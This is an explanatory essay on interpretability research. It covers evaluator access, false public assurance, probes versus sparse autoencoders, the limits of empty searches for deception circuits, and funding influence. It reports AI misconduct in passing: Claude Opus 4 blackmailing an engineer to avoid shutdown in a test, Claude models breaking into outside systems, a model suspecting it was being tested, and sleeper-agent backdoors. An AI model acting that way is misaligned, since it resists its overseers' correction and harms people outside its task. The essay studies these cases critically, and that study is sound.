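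Less is known about access at OpenAI. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors and will announce details within weeks. It had just fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

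Both companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says that without uniform rules, outside evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic".

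Full access to a model's internals might not help Carla either, because someone would still have to look for her problem. SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, and METR is investigating incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Faculty plans to check, among other things, whether models behave as intended, which could cover discrimination in hiring if Anthropic and Faculty decide that it should.

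### A case that would settle it

The most direct evidence for the reply would be a documented case in which a finding from a model's internals changed the outcome for an affected person. For example, an auditor might discover that a deployed hiring model relied on a proxy for gender that ordinary tests had missed, and a court or employer might reverse some rejections as a result. The record would have to show that the finding caused the reversal. Orgad and colleagues describe no such case among the uses of interpretability in their main text. Karvonen and Marks changed a model's recommendations, but those recommendations affected no real applicants.

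One case would show that such help is possible, but a controlled trial could test whether it is the best way to help. Researchers could build a hiring model with known faults, such as false dates in some records and a hidden stand-in for gender, and recruit lawyers to represent the applicants it rejects. All the lawyers would receive their clients' records and be able to question the model, and half would also have an expert who could study its internals. If both groups got the same number of wrong decisions reversed, Carla would do better to ask for her record than for a list of features.

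## Whether interpretability results give the public false assurance

Unlike Carla, most people will never receive a list of features. If they hear about research on model internals at all, it will be from a news story, a company announcement or a politician who has read one. Critics worry that such accounts leave people believing that somebody understands these systems and has them under control.

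Critics worry that interpretability findings could falsely reassure the public. Researchers publish a finding about a small part of a model, and they or others describe it with imagery from microscopy, biology or brain scanning. Outsiders, who can't check the finding, may then conclude that researchers understand the whole system, and perhaps that it needs less regulation.

### How accurate findings could mislead

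Interpretability results can give the public false assurance even if nobody lies. Sharkey and colleagues urge interpretability researchers to present results carefully, and cite Ananny and Crawford (2018) for the point that people can use selective transparency to mislead. Ananny and Crawford wrote two years before the term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared publicly, so their warning is about transparency in general.

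Suppose a company studies 20 behaviours of a model, finds a clear explanation for five, and publishes five diagrams. Every diagram is accurate, but someone who sees only the diagrams can't tell that the method failed three times out of four. Lindsey and colleagues disclosed a similar success rate when they published the Dallas experiment, but a newspaper article about the experiment could easily leave that rate out.

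Comparisons to biology and medicine may also give the public false assurance. Lindsey and colleagues put "biology" in their title, and Amodei compares the tool he hopes for to an MRI. Doctors know roughly how often a scan misses a tumour because they can compare scans with what surgeons later find. Nobody has a comparable record for language models, although exercises with planted flaws, like the one at Anthropic, could start one.

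Outsiders with the right skills can independently check a result on an open model, but doing so on a closed one is much harder. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) reports that outside audits of the most advanced systems had relied mainly on sending queries and reading the outputs. Auditors who could also see weights and activations could interpret a model more thoroughly and attack it more effectively. METR now has much closer access to Anthropic, but most people still have to trust what a company announces about a closed model.

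### The investor who told Parliament the problem was solved

The clearest documented case involves a false statement by a venture capital firm, not an interpretability researcher. In 2023, the American firm Andreessen Horowitz sent written evidence to an inquiry into large language models by the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety guidelines often point to the "black box" nature of models, meaning that people can't see the logic behind their conclusions. It then told the committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which it said ensured the integrity of open-source models.

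Researchers had not resolved this problem. In their January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues quote the claim, call it false, and give it as an example of lobbyists using modest progress in interpretability to oppose regulation. The review's contributors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it combines many people's views, and individual contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

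Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in an open letter to President Biden in November 2023. According to *Lies and deception*, an article about the firm's later campaign against a California AI safety bill, the head of mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, eventually retracted it. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he hadn't proofread it and agreed that the claim was wrong.

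The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee doesn't seem to have believed the firm's claim. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee's report, cites the firm's evidence on other subjects, such as the risk of losing commercial ground to countries with different values. But it still uses the term "black box" for the models, because people can't always trace how a model gets from a particular input to an output, and adds only that efforts to improve this are under way. The committee also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies.

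In this case, officials received a false assurance and did not repeat it. But one committee is a very small sample, and this one was unusually well equipped, especially compared with a minister who has ten minutes to read a briefing. It heard from 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence and had an Oxford computer scientist as its adviser.

Safety researchers have disagreed about whether their own field shares the blame when officials come to believe interpretability is solved. Some say researchers should ask where the idea came from, and that confident paper titles may contribute to it. They want researchers to write in ways that make their results harder for lobbyists to misuse. Others reply that Anthropic's team has always been clear about how much remains to be done, and that the error was the investor's alone.

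Chris Olah's comments to the *New York Times* in 2024 give some support to both sides. He said that many challenges lay ahead, but that the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. A hopeful reader might remember only the second point. However, Andreessen Horowitz had already made its claim by then, so the firm can't have based it on his comments.

### Safety-washing and the opposite complaint

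Some of the people who most fear an AI catastrophe accuse the laboratories of safety-washing. One of them, who had given a talk on the subject at MIT, called the work of Olah's team brilliant but extremely early, and thought that for now it helped companies such as Anthropic more with safety-washing than with reducing existential risk. The critic argued that companies have reasons to use interpretability to make models more capable, but few reasons to accept monitoring and control. The critic also argued that an advanced system would learn from its environment and do some of its reasoning there, for example by keeping notes, so nobody could understand it from its internals alone. FAccT researchers also say that studying a model isn't enough, though they are thinking of hospitals and courts rather than AI systems that outwit their developers.

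In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, written in the same period, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gives more technical reasons for doubt. One of his targets is "enumerative safety", the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and check them for signs of danger. He objects that features aren't dangerous in themselves. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that can simply recognise guns. He argues that the danger depends on what the model can do by combining its features, such as hacking, and that a system could deceive people even if no single part of it looked harmful.

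Segerie also quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger on a harder problem. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may not have planned to do so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for the jungle. If so, even a perfect search of the model's current reasoning would find no such plan, and the model might still act badly when it got the chance.

Segerie predicted that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had discovered deception in a model, ordinary prompting would probably have played a large part. The record since then is mixed. Studying internals did reveal Claude Mythos Preview's unspoken suspicion of tests, but people can discover the actions that have caused the most alarm by reading logs. (Segerie says he deliberately made his claims too strong to provoke discussion, and that he still considers the research commendable.)

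The opposite complaint is that companies exaggerate how mysterious their models are. Salvaggio's *The Black Box Myth* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) discusses a test in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. The scenario let it either blackmail the engineer or accept being shut down, and 84% of its responses involved blackmail. Axios, reporting on the test, reminded readers that the inner workings of such models are a black box. Salvaggio replies that the model produced text to suit the scenario it was given. In his view, the black box is a matter of statistics, not hidden moral reasoning, and the myth helps sell AI and diverts concern from real people to hypothetical systems.

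Salvaggio calls interpretability "a real and fascinating area of research", but says it isn't transparency. A company could publish its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model), its training data and the criteria it uses to assess that data without tracing any circuits. This is a strong point, and it also applies to Beth's hospital, which could have told patients that its network predicted spending.

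He is less convincing when he says that we know how language models work because they tend to produce what was common in their training data. Nobody could have used that explanation to predict that suppressing Mythos Preview's representations of being tested would make it behave worse, so researchers had to try it to find out.

False reassurance from interpretability research would lead people to think models are better understood than they are, while companies overselling the mystery would lead people to think models are stranger than they are. Both could happen, even to the same person. Amodei's essay says that nobody understands these systems and that a reliable diagnostic may be on the way. A reader could finish it thinking that AI is alarming and that Anthropic is the right company to deal with it. If Anthropic's tools turned out not to work, that reader would have misplaced confidence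 in the company rather than in any particular model.

### What readers conclude

Neither Salvaggio nor those who allege safety-washing offer evidence of what readers conclude from interpretability research. The nearest evidence in this dispute is research cited by Fazelpour, in which experts relied more on an AI system when it came with explanations. But those experts were using the system, not reading a news story about it. The rest of the argument depends on a claim about readers' psychology that is so far a plausible guess.

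Testing this wouldn't be expensive. Researchers could show 1,200 adults a short article about the Dallas experiment, with 300 people reading each of four versions. One version would compare the method to a brain scan, one would say that it gave satisfying insight on only a quarter of prompts, one would include both statements, and one would include neither. Everyone would then estimate how much of the model's behaviour researchers can explain, and say whether the government should require safety tests.

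If the brain scan raised people's estimates and lowered their support for tests, that would support the critics. If the added sentence cancelled the effect, it would be an easy remedy. Running the same experiment on parliamentary staff would be even more useful, since they write the briefings.

### A leading method loses to a simpler one

Interpretability research gives false assurance only if its results don't justify that assurance. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, then their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott discuss the decision in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the DeepMind team's tests, sparse autoencoders did worse than a probe, a simple baseline, at detecting harmful intent in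 users' prompts.

One possible reason follows from how the two methods work. A probe reads the activations h directly and calculates a score, w·h + b, where w and b are numbers it learned from labelled examples. A classifier based on a sparse autoencoder sees only z, the list of features. Since the features never reconstruct the activations perfectly,

h = D(z) + e

where e is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. If some of the evidence of harmful intent is in e, the probe can use it and the other classifier can't. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest two further possibilities: that some concepts are spread too widely across the network for this method, or that the model doesn't work with a neat set of human concepts at all.

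This result counts against sparse autoencoders on one kind of task, but not against studying internals in general, because a probe reads internals too. But a probe doesn't reveal a mechanism. A company could use one to catch harmful requests without understanding how its model handles them, and presenting that success as proof of understanding would be misleading. Probes also have to be trained to find something in particular. Anthropic still used a sparse autoencoder on Mythos Preview in 2026 to see which features were influencing the model's behaviour.

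The announcement is also weak evidence against the critics, because a frontier laboratory told the public that its favoured method had disappointed. But one announcement doesn't show that companies usually disclose disappointing results. Sharkey and colleagues say that companies publish more selectively than universities and often have financial conflicts of interest.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's wider case

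Hendrycks and Hiscott think disappointments like DeepMind's were to be expected. They argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule. They also argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph of explanation takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture everything the model did, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation will tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

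This is a good argument against claims to have explained a whole model, but it is weaker against explanations with a narrow aim. For example, CLIP has neurons that respond both to a thing and to the written word for it. That finding leaves out almost everything else about the network, yet it predicts a whole class of errors.

They also review a decade of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. In a 2020 study, saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values, which suggests the maps weren't showing what the model had learned. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and found a clear pattern that vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and identified components involved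 in one task. Those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

Saliency maps are poor evidence against mechanistic interpretability, since Olah chose that name partly to distinguish his work from them. The BERT and Chinchilla results are more relevant to public assurance. Someone could have announced the original BERT pattern in good faith and with real data, and the public would still have been wrong to rely on it.

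Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That was harsh in May 2025, and it is harder to defend now that Karvonen and Marks have reduced racial gaps in simulated hiring by intervening on activations. But their success partly supports the AI Frontiers essay, which recommends "representation engineering", a family of methods that work with patterns across many neurons instead of tracing circuits. Karvonen and Marks's method is of this kind. (Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, so he is recommending his own line of research.)

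Sharkey and colleagues had already defended interpretability research against such complaints. They accept that interpretability methods don't generally outperform methods that ignore internals, and that some researchers leave out the comparison or judge their tools by lenient standards. But they argue that if a method comes close to its rivals, further progress could soon put it ahead, especially on problems where understanding matters most. This is a reason to continue the research, but not to feel safer today.

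### What an empty search proves

Barez and colleagues, who include many researchers in the field, are more optimistic than Hendrycks and Hiscott. In their survey, they say they think understanding how models work can help make them safer. They cite experiments on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave badly only in certain conditions. Standard tests of behaviour missed the problem, but researchers detected it from the models' activations. Even so, Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability is "not a panacea" and should be one safeguard among several.

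They also share the critics' main worry, and suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of the research. In their example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit, when the circuit could be in the other 70%.

Some invented numbers show how little the announcement should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model contains such a circuit, and let c be the share of the computations that the team examines. Suppose the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and the team would recognise it if they came across it. After they find nothing, the probability that it exists is

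p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If a model has a 20% chance of containing a deception circuit, and a team examines 30% of its computations and finds none, the probability falls only to 15%. If the team had examined 90% of the computations, it would have fallen to 2.4%. If they examined 30% but would recognise the circuit only half the time, it would be 17.5%. The statement "we found no deception circuit" is true in all three cases. Real teams are in a worse position because they don't have a reliable way to measure what share of the computations they have examined.

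Researchers may also be looking in the wrong place. They often study a simplified stand-in for the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and two networks can give the same answers by different methods. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism missing from the stand-in could therefore still exist in the model. Intervening on the original model, as in the California swap, can confirm a mechanism researchers have found, but it doesn't help with one they haven't thought of. Interventions can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a steering vector (a direction developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour) has no effect on a new kind of input, the system raises no error.

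Even thorough explanations of neural networks sometimes have to be revised. In 2023, researchers published an account of how neural networks learn operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. These networks were learning well-defined mathematical operations, and there is no reason to expect fewer corrections to explanations of a model that gives medical advice.

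Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and to limit their claims accordingly. A team might say that it found no deception circuit among the top 10% of connections by estimated influence, rather than that no deception circuit exists. Anthropic already does something like this when it lists the limitations of its alignment assessment in a risk report. But headlines may leave out the caveats in a long technical document, even when they quote it accurately.

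### Auditing the claims

More careful wording would help only if someone could check the result behind it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that the field has no standard way to check results. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their inconsistent methods prevented a proper comparison. A company that wanted to rely on either paper for a medical product couldn't have certified that the paper's conclusions were sound.

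Lan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey by Barez and colleagues, propose a public platform where review continues after publication. Researchers could post critiques, failed replications and partial results at any time, and experts would turn the practices that worked best into guidelines. The platform would also record which arguments each claim depends on. In the Dallas experiment, for example, the claim that Claude identified Texas as a step toward answering "Austin" depends partly on the labels researchers gave to certain units and partly on the interventions. If someone showed that a label was wrong, readers could see which conclusions were still supported.

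Barez and colleagues propose a complementary framework for evaluating mechanistic claims on five dimensions. They admit that turning it into shared benchmarks is unfinished work. One option is to test methods on toy models whose mechanisms researchers already know, so they can see when a method fails. Interpretability tools lack the error rates that an MRI has, and these tests would begin to supply them, though a method that works on a toy model might not work on Claude.

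Both proposals come from within the field, and neither solves the problem of access. Reviewers could rerun an experiment on an open model, but they would need the company's help with a closed one. A better review system would not have stopped Andreessen Horowitz from writing to the Lords, but it might have helped the committee's clerk, who could have compared the word "resolved" with the strongest claim that reviewers had accepted.

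## Who funds interpretability research and where its researchers work

Money can influence which studies researchers run and which results companies publish. Reviewers can expose a wrong claim, but they can't see studies that nobody ran or results that a company withheld. Critics speak of industry capture when companies with a stake in a field's results shape its questions, methods or findings. Morreale and colleagues made this kind of charge against mechanistic interpretability without counting funders or employers. Some such counts exist, but most cover AI safety or AI research in general.

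### Three ways money could shape the field

Funders can capture a field without anyone falsifying a result, because they influence which questions researchers ask. A laboratory that has to monitor its own models will pay people to study monitoring, but it has little reason to pay anyone to study how a hospital chose its prediction target. If this influence is strong, researchers with different funders should study different topics, and their topics should change when their funding does.

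A company can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company and a university each test a method on 20 tasks, and it works on eight of them in both cases. The university publishes everything, so its readers see a success rate of 40%. The company publishes its eight successes and two of its 12 failures, so its readers see 80%. If companies often do this, their published results should look better than universities' results with the same methods, and outsiders who try the methods should get worse results than the companies reported.

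The hope of a job can influence people whom no company has paid. A student who wants to join a laboratory's interpretability team may choose a project the team will like and avoid writing criticism. If students do this, their topics would follow those of the teams that are hiring, and criticism would come mostly from people who aren't looking for work there, such as tenured professors and former employees.

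### From a reading group to a laboratory

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, opens with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a society whose members read books like *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the dangers of AI, and decides to make a career of reducing them. The student first takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads papers posted on the same forums and realises that the community that influenced these decisions is also influencing how companies, universities and governments think about AI.

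The paper is the closest thing to an ethnography of this community. Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where it recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, so that newcomers meet the community's moral convictions and its factual claims together. Members then take jobs across industry, academia and policy organisations, which keeps the community's ideas in circulation. (An announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, describes a related project by Ahmed and her colleagues on how alignment researchers go about their work.)

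Ahmed and colleagues write about AI safety in general. Their account makes the hiring route plausible, because students get a worldview, research questions and a likely employer from the same people. But a description of a culture can't show what its members would have studied if they had never joined it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe confirm some of the steps by which people enter interpretability research. Many elite universities have student societies that discuss existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over meals. Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) has been a key way into the field for people from outside machine learning. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, which left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. Laboratories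 also train newcomers themselves, as Anthropic does through its Fellows Program.

Interpretability researchers move between laboratories, universities and small organisations. The Circuits researchers and Samuel Marks all went to Anthropic. Newer employers include Goodfire, Transluce and Simplex, part of a wave of small interpretability organisations founded around 2024.

The people who select newcomers to interpretability research have a good deal of influence over what the next generation studies, and some of them work for the companies whose models the newcomers will examine. It is not unusual in technical fields, including chemistry, for newcomers to train with people who may later hire them.

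### Charities, governments and investors

The best-known criticism of AI safety funding is aimed at philanthropists rather than laboratories. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism was driving the research agenda for AI in general and creating a race to proliferate harmful systems. The essay appeared in *WIRED* a month after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors.

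*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset that one person compiled by hand, allows a rough check. It records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including individual grants that total $763.6 million. Some of the largest funders are listed below.

| Funder | Type | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Philanthropic | $177 million |
| UK AI Security Institute and its taskforce | Government | $159 million |
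| SFF (Survival and Flourishing Fund) | Philanthropic | $144 million |
| ARIA, a British research agency | Government | $74 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Philanthropic | $39 million |
| Canada's AI safety institute | Government | $36.5 million |

Gebru's claim fits the years before her essay better than the years since. Open Philanthropy, a charity with close ties to effective altruism and concerns about dangerous AI, provided most of the early money. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, which went on to build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Around 2023, however, governments overtook philanthropists as the main source of new grants.

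FTX's role was also smaller than its promises. Ahmed and colleagues say that the money Bankman-Fried committed helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it launched, but the named grants it made to AI safety before the collapse came to only $18.7 million. (A pledge can still change what people plan to work on, even if the money never arrives.)

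The dataset attributes only $1.04 million in funding to interpretability, compared with $326.1 million to field-building, which includes fellowships and support for new organisations, and $96.7 million to evaluations. Over the same period, the dataset's count of papers on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

Saphra and Wiegreffe, by contrast, say that effective altruist charities have given "millions" for mechanistic interpretability research. Much of the difference probably comes from how the dataset classifies grants. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $20.1 million in 2021 and 2022, which the dataset counts as funding for AI control (methods for limiting the damage a misaligned model could do). But Redwood also published methods for testing interpretability hypotheses in 2022. Field-building grants may also support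 trainees who work on circuits. The $1.04 million is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

Even several times that amount would be small compared with private funding. Investors have put $50 million into Goodfire alone, and unlike a charity, they expect a return. Lists of grants also leave out what laboratories spend on salaries and computing for their own interpretability teams. Companies and their investors are probably the first place to look for funders with the power to influence this research, but the case against them still needs evidence that they have used that power.

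### What academics gained from a new label

Saphra and Wiegreffe ask why older academic researchers began to call their work "mechanistic". The newer community accounted for much of the growth in interpretability, and using the word signalled that a researcher was taking part in that community's discussions. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that students need advisors and funders need people to fund. The word attracted students, and they quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who observed that doctoral applicants were most excited about "mechanistic interpretability".

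A linguist who studies verb agreement could start calling an experiment mechanistic without changing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the older community still drew more on linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines. On this evidence, incentives changed what academics called their work but may have changed the work itself much less.

Their account of sparse autoencoders is more troubling. They note that the whole mechanistic interpretability community often focuses on Anthropic's work, and that Anthropic's promising 2023 results with sparse autoencoders prompted many papers from other groups. Language researchers had been interested in sparse representations for years, but only a paper from Anthropic made the method a priority for so many people at once.

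The first route predicts this, since one company's choice of topic spread to people it didn't employ, but a good idea could spread the same way. The timing of any later decline in interest could help distinguish the two explanations. People who adopted the method for its results should have lost interest as the results disappointed, whoever reported them, while people who adopted it to be employable should have lost interest when laboratories stopped hiring for it. Google DeepMind's decision in 2025 to give sparse autoencoders lower priority would be a natural test case, but the company announced disappointing results at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

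### Big Tech's money in AI as a whole

The largest study of industry money covers AI research in general and doesn't separate out interpretability. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, mainly from 2018 to 2022, and identified each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. The share of papers with a company among their acknowledged funders rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

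| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Share of references to the ten most-cited fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 77% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 75% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 72% |

The typical industry-funded paper received about twice as many citations as one with public or non-profit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas emphasise that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% of the other groups. But they calculated these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. The industry group's h-index was 570, which means that 570 of its 4,801 papers, or about 12%, had at least 570 citations each. This method favours small groups, because an h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers. If the industry group doubled in size and its papers were just as good, its percentage would fall.

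The medians are a fairer comparison, but they don't show that the money caused the citations. Companies hire well-known researchers, give them more computing power, and publish widely cited tools such as PyTorch, a software library from Meta. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of only 0.133 between funding type and citations. By the usual calculation, which squares the correlation, funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% they report.

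The title also refers to "greater insularity", but the results on this are weaker than the title suggests. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than papers in general did. The equivalent gap was even larger for publicly funded papers and for papers with no funding, so industry-funded work was the least insular of the three on this measure.

The last column of the table is a more useful test of the first route. Papers with industry money concentrated slightly more on the ten most popular fields. But these fields are as broad as computer vision or linguistics, so a company could pay for a hundred papers on circuits and none on discrimination within one field, and the percentages might not change.

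The study would also miss much of the research at issue, because its database did not include NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and Anthropic has published many of its interpretability findings on its own website. The study also relies on acknowledgements to identify funding. A Google employee has no grant to acknowledge, so some papers that a company paid for entirely may count as having no funding. Gnewuch and Ruas acknowledge that their method probably understates industry's presence.

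### What researchers concede about companies

Some interpretability researchers are themselves concerned about industry's influence. In their review of the field's open problems, Sharkey and colleagues write that private research teams strongly influence its work. They credit industry with resources and findings that advanced the field considerably. But they also point to companies' selective publication, conflicts of interest and limited transparency, and warn that interpretability could serve corporate interests at the expense of safety.

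This claim deserves some weight because the review's contributors know the field and include employees of such companies, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But they give no estimate of how many results companies withhold, and they don't say whether the missing results are worse than the published ones. A company may leave a result unpublished because the experiment failed, because publishing it would help competitors, or because nobody had time to write it up.

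Laboratories sometimes publish results that count against their own methods. DeepMind did so with sparse autoencoders, and Lindsey and colleagues disclosed their method's low success rate. The accusation that companies report only good news is therefore false, but they could still be hiding most of their failures while publishing a few.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, two of them on mechanistic interpretability, for evidence of independent checks. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in substance. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded all of them alone. The sample also can't show whether such checks are rarer for company research than for university research.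 If hardly anyone checks anyone else's results, part of the problem lies in the field's habits and would remain even if every laboratory closed its interpretability team.

### The cost of research with people

Critics often point out that safety research rarely involves human participants. In Silva and Oduro's study, 72% of the safety papers were on interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training, and data from participants were very rare. Industry influence could explain this, but so could limited budgets.

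For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. One interviewee had planned a neuroscience experiment on how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. Another said computational work cost "less than a thousand dollars per paper". These two figures exaggerate a real difference in cost. Neuroscience experiments are among the most expensive kinds of research with people, and a dozen interviews would cost far less than $300,000. The lower figure can hardly include salaries, and training a sparse autoencoder on a large model would cost far more than $1,000.

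Lack of time may be a greater obstacle to research with people than lack of funding. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated time as a barrier at 2.6 on average, funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies with human subjects and longed to go back to building a benchmark, which takes a few months "and then it's done".

Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines in how much time, money or access to participants held researchers back. Yet ethics papers use data from participants far more often than safety papers do. These constraints may explain why such research is uncommon in both fields, but they can't explain why it's so much rarer in safety.

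Researchers disagree about what human studies can tell them. Bo and colleagues asked people to rate how useful human and non-human methods are for several risks. For a serious present-day risk, their model estimates that sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than non-human methods on average, while technical researchers rated them 0.42 points more useful. For a serious future risk, technical researchers' estimated preference for human methods falls to 0.09 points. A technical researcher who worries about a future catastrophe may therefore see almost no advantage in studying people, regardless of who funds the work. That view is reasonable for research into what happens inside Claude, but not for research into whether an overseer can use the findings.

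The same survey offers some evidence against influence through hiring. Respondents rated the effect on their careers at 0.93, lower than any other barrier. But most of them worked in universities, and the question was about research with people, not about criticising a possible employer. The interviews also show pressure that arose without any company interfering. A doctoral student whose advisor cared only about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" the social questions while making the thesis look like standard AI research. Another feared that running human studies would make colleagues in theoretical AI take her less seriously because she was a woman.

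Where researchers work also affects how easily they can run experiments on people. Interviewees said that companies and non-profits often have no formal ethics review, which universities require before such experiments. A manager at one non-profit dealt with this by funding fellowships for university students. An interpretability team at a start-up might want to test its explanations on rejected job applicants but have no established way to get the study approved.

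### FAccT and company money

Corporate funding is also a problem in the critics' own field. FAccT has had a dispute about it, which Young and colleagues addressed in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech.

If financial ties alone discredited research, they would discredit much of the literature on AI ethics as well as the literature on circuits. The 59% is more useful as a warning that the three routes apply to everyone. For example, a fairness researcher who hopes for a company grant might study how to adjust a hiring model's scores and avoid asking whether the employer should use a model at all. Companies could plausibly influence both fields by encouraging technical work in each. The disagreement between safety and ethics researchers would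 then matter less than one between people with and without company funding.

### Data that would show capture

The most direct test of the first route would compare topics by funder. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) already sorts the companies' safety papers by approach and considers the companies' incentives. The test would also need to apply the same categories to papers by university researchers, grouped by whether the researchers have company money, philanthropic or government money, or neither. Silva and Oduro's 761 interpretability papers would be a good sample to start with, if someone recorded employers as well as acknowledgements.

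A difference in topics wouldn't prove capture, however. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* leaves aside how promising each approach is and which institutions are well placed to pursue it. Laboratories may study the internals of frontier models simply because they have the weights. Following the same researchers over time would make the comparison more convincing. If a professor's topics moved towards a company's interests after its grant began and back when the grant ended, her own curiosity would be a less likely explanation.

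Detecting selective publication requires a record of what researchers set out to do. Navaie proposes that alignment researchers register their hypotheses in advance, report null results, and disclose their funding and any access that an independent replicator wouldn't have. Anyone could then calculate the share of registered studies that each kind of institution left unpublished. Suppose that companies and universities each registered 100 interpretability studies, and 60 in each group failed. If universities published 45 of their failures and companies published 15, that would be strong evidence that companies publish selectively. If both published 15, the problem would be a reluctance to report failure across the field.

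Training programmes that turn away applicants nearly as good as those they accept could help test whether laboratories influence research through hiring. Researchers could take 100 people who narrowly won a place and 100 who narrowly missed one, and compare what they published over the next three years and where they went to work. If the first group wrote many more papers on the laboratories' preferred methods, the programme probably influenced their choices. To find out whether the prospect of a job also discouraged criticism, the researchers would have to count papers that challenged a laboratory's claims, and compare people applying for jobs there with people who had stopped applying.

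Laboratories could provide the scarcest data themselves, by publishing a yearly list of the interpretability projects they started and what became of each one.

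## What companies gain from understanding their own models

Laboratories presumably expect to benefit from the interpretability research they fund. They might gain a better reputation, easier recruitment, influence over regulation, more reliable products or faster progress, and other companies now sell interpretability tools. Any of these could motivate the research without making it bad, just as drug companies can profit from vaccines that work.

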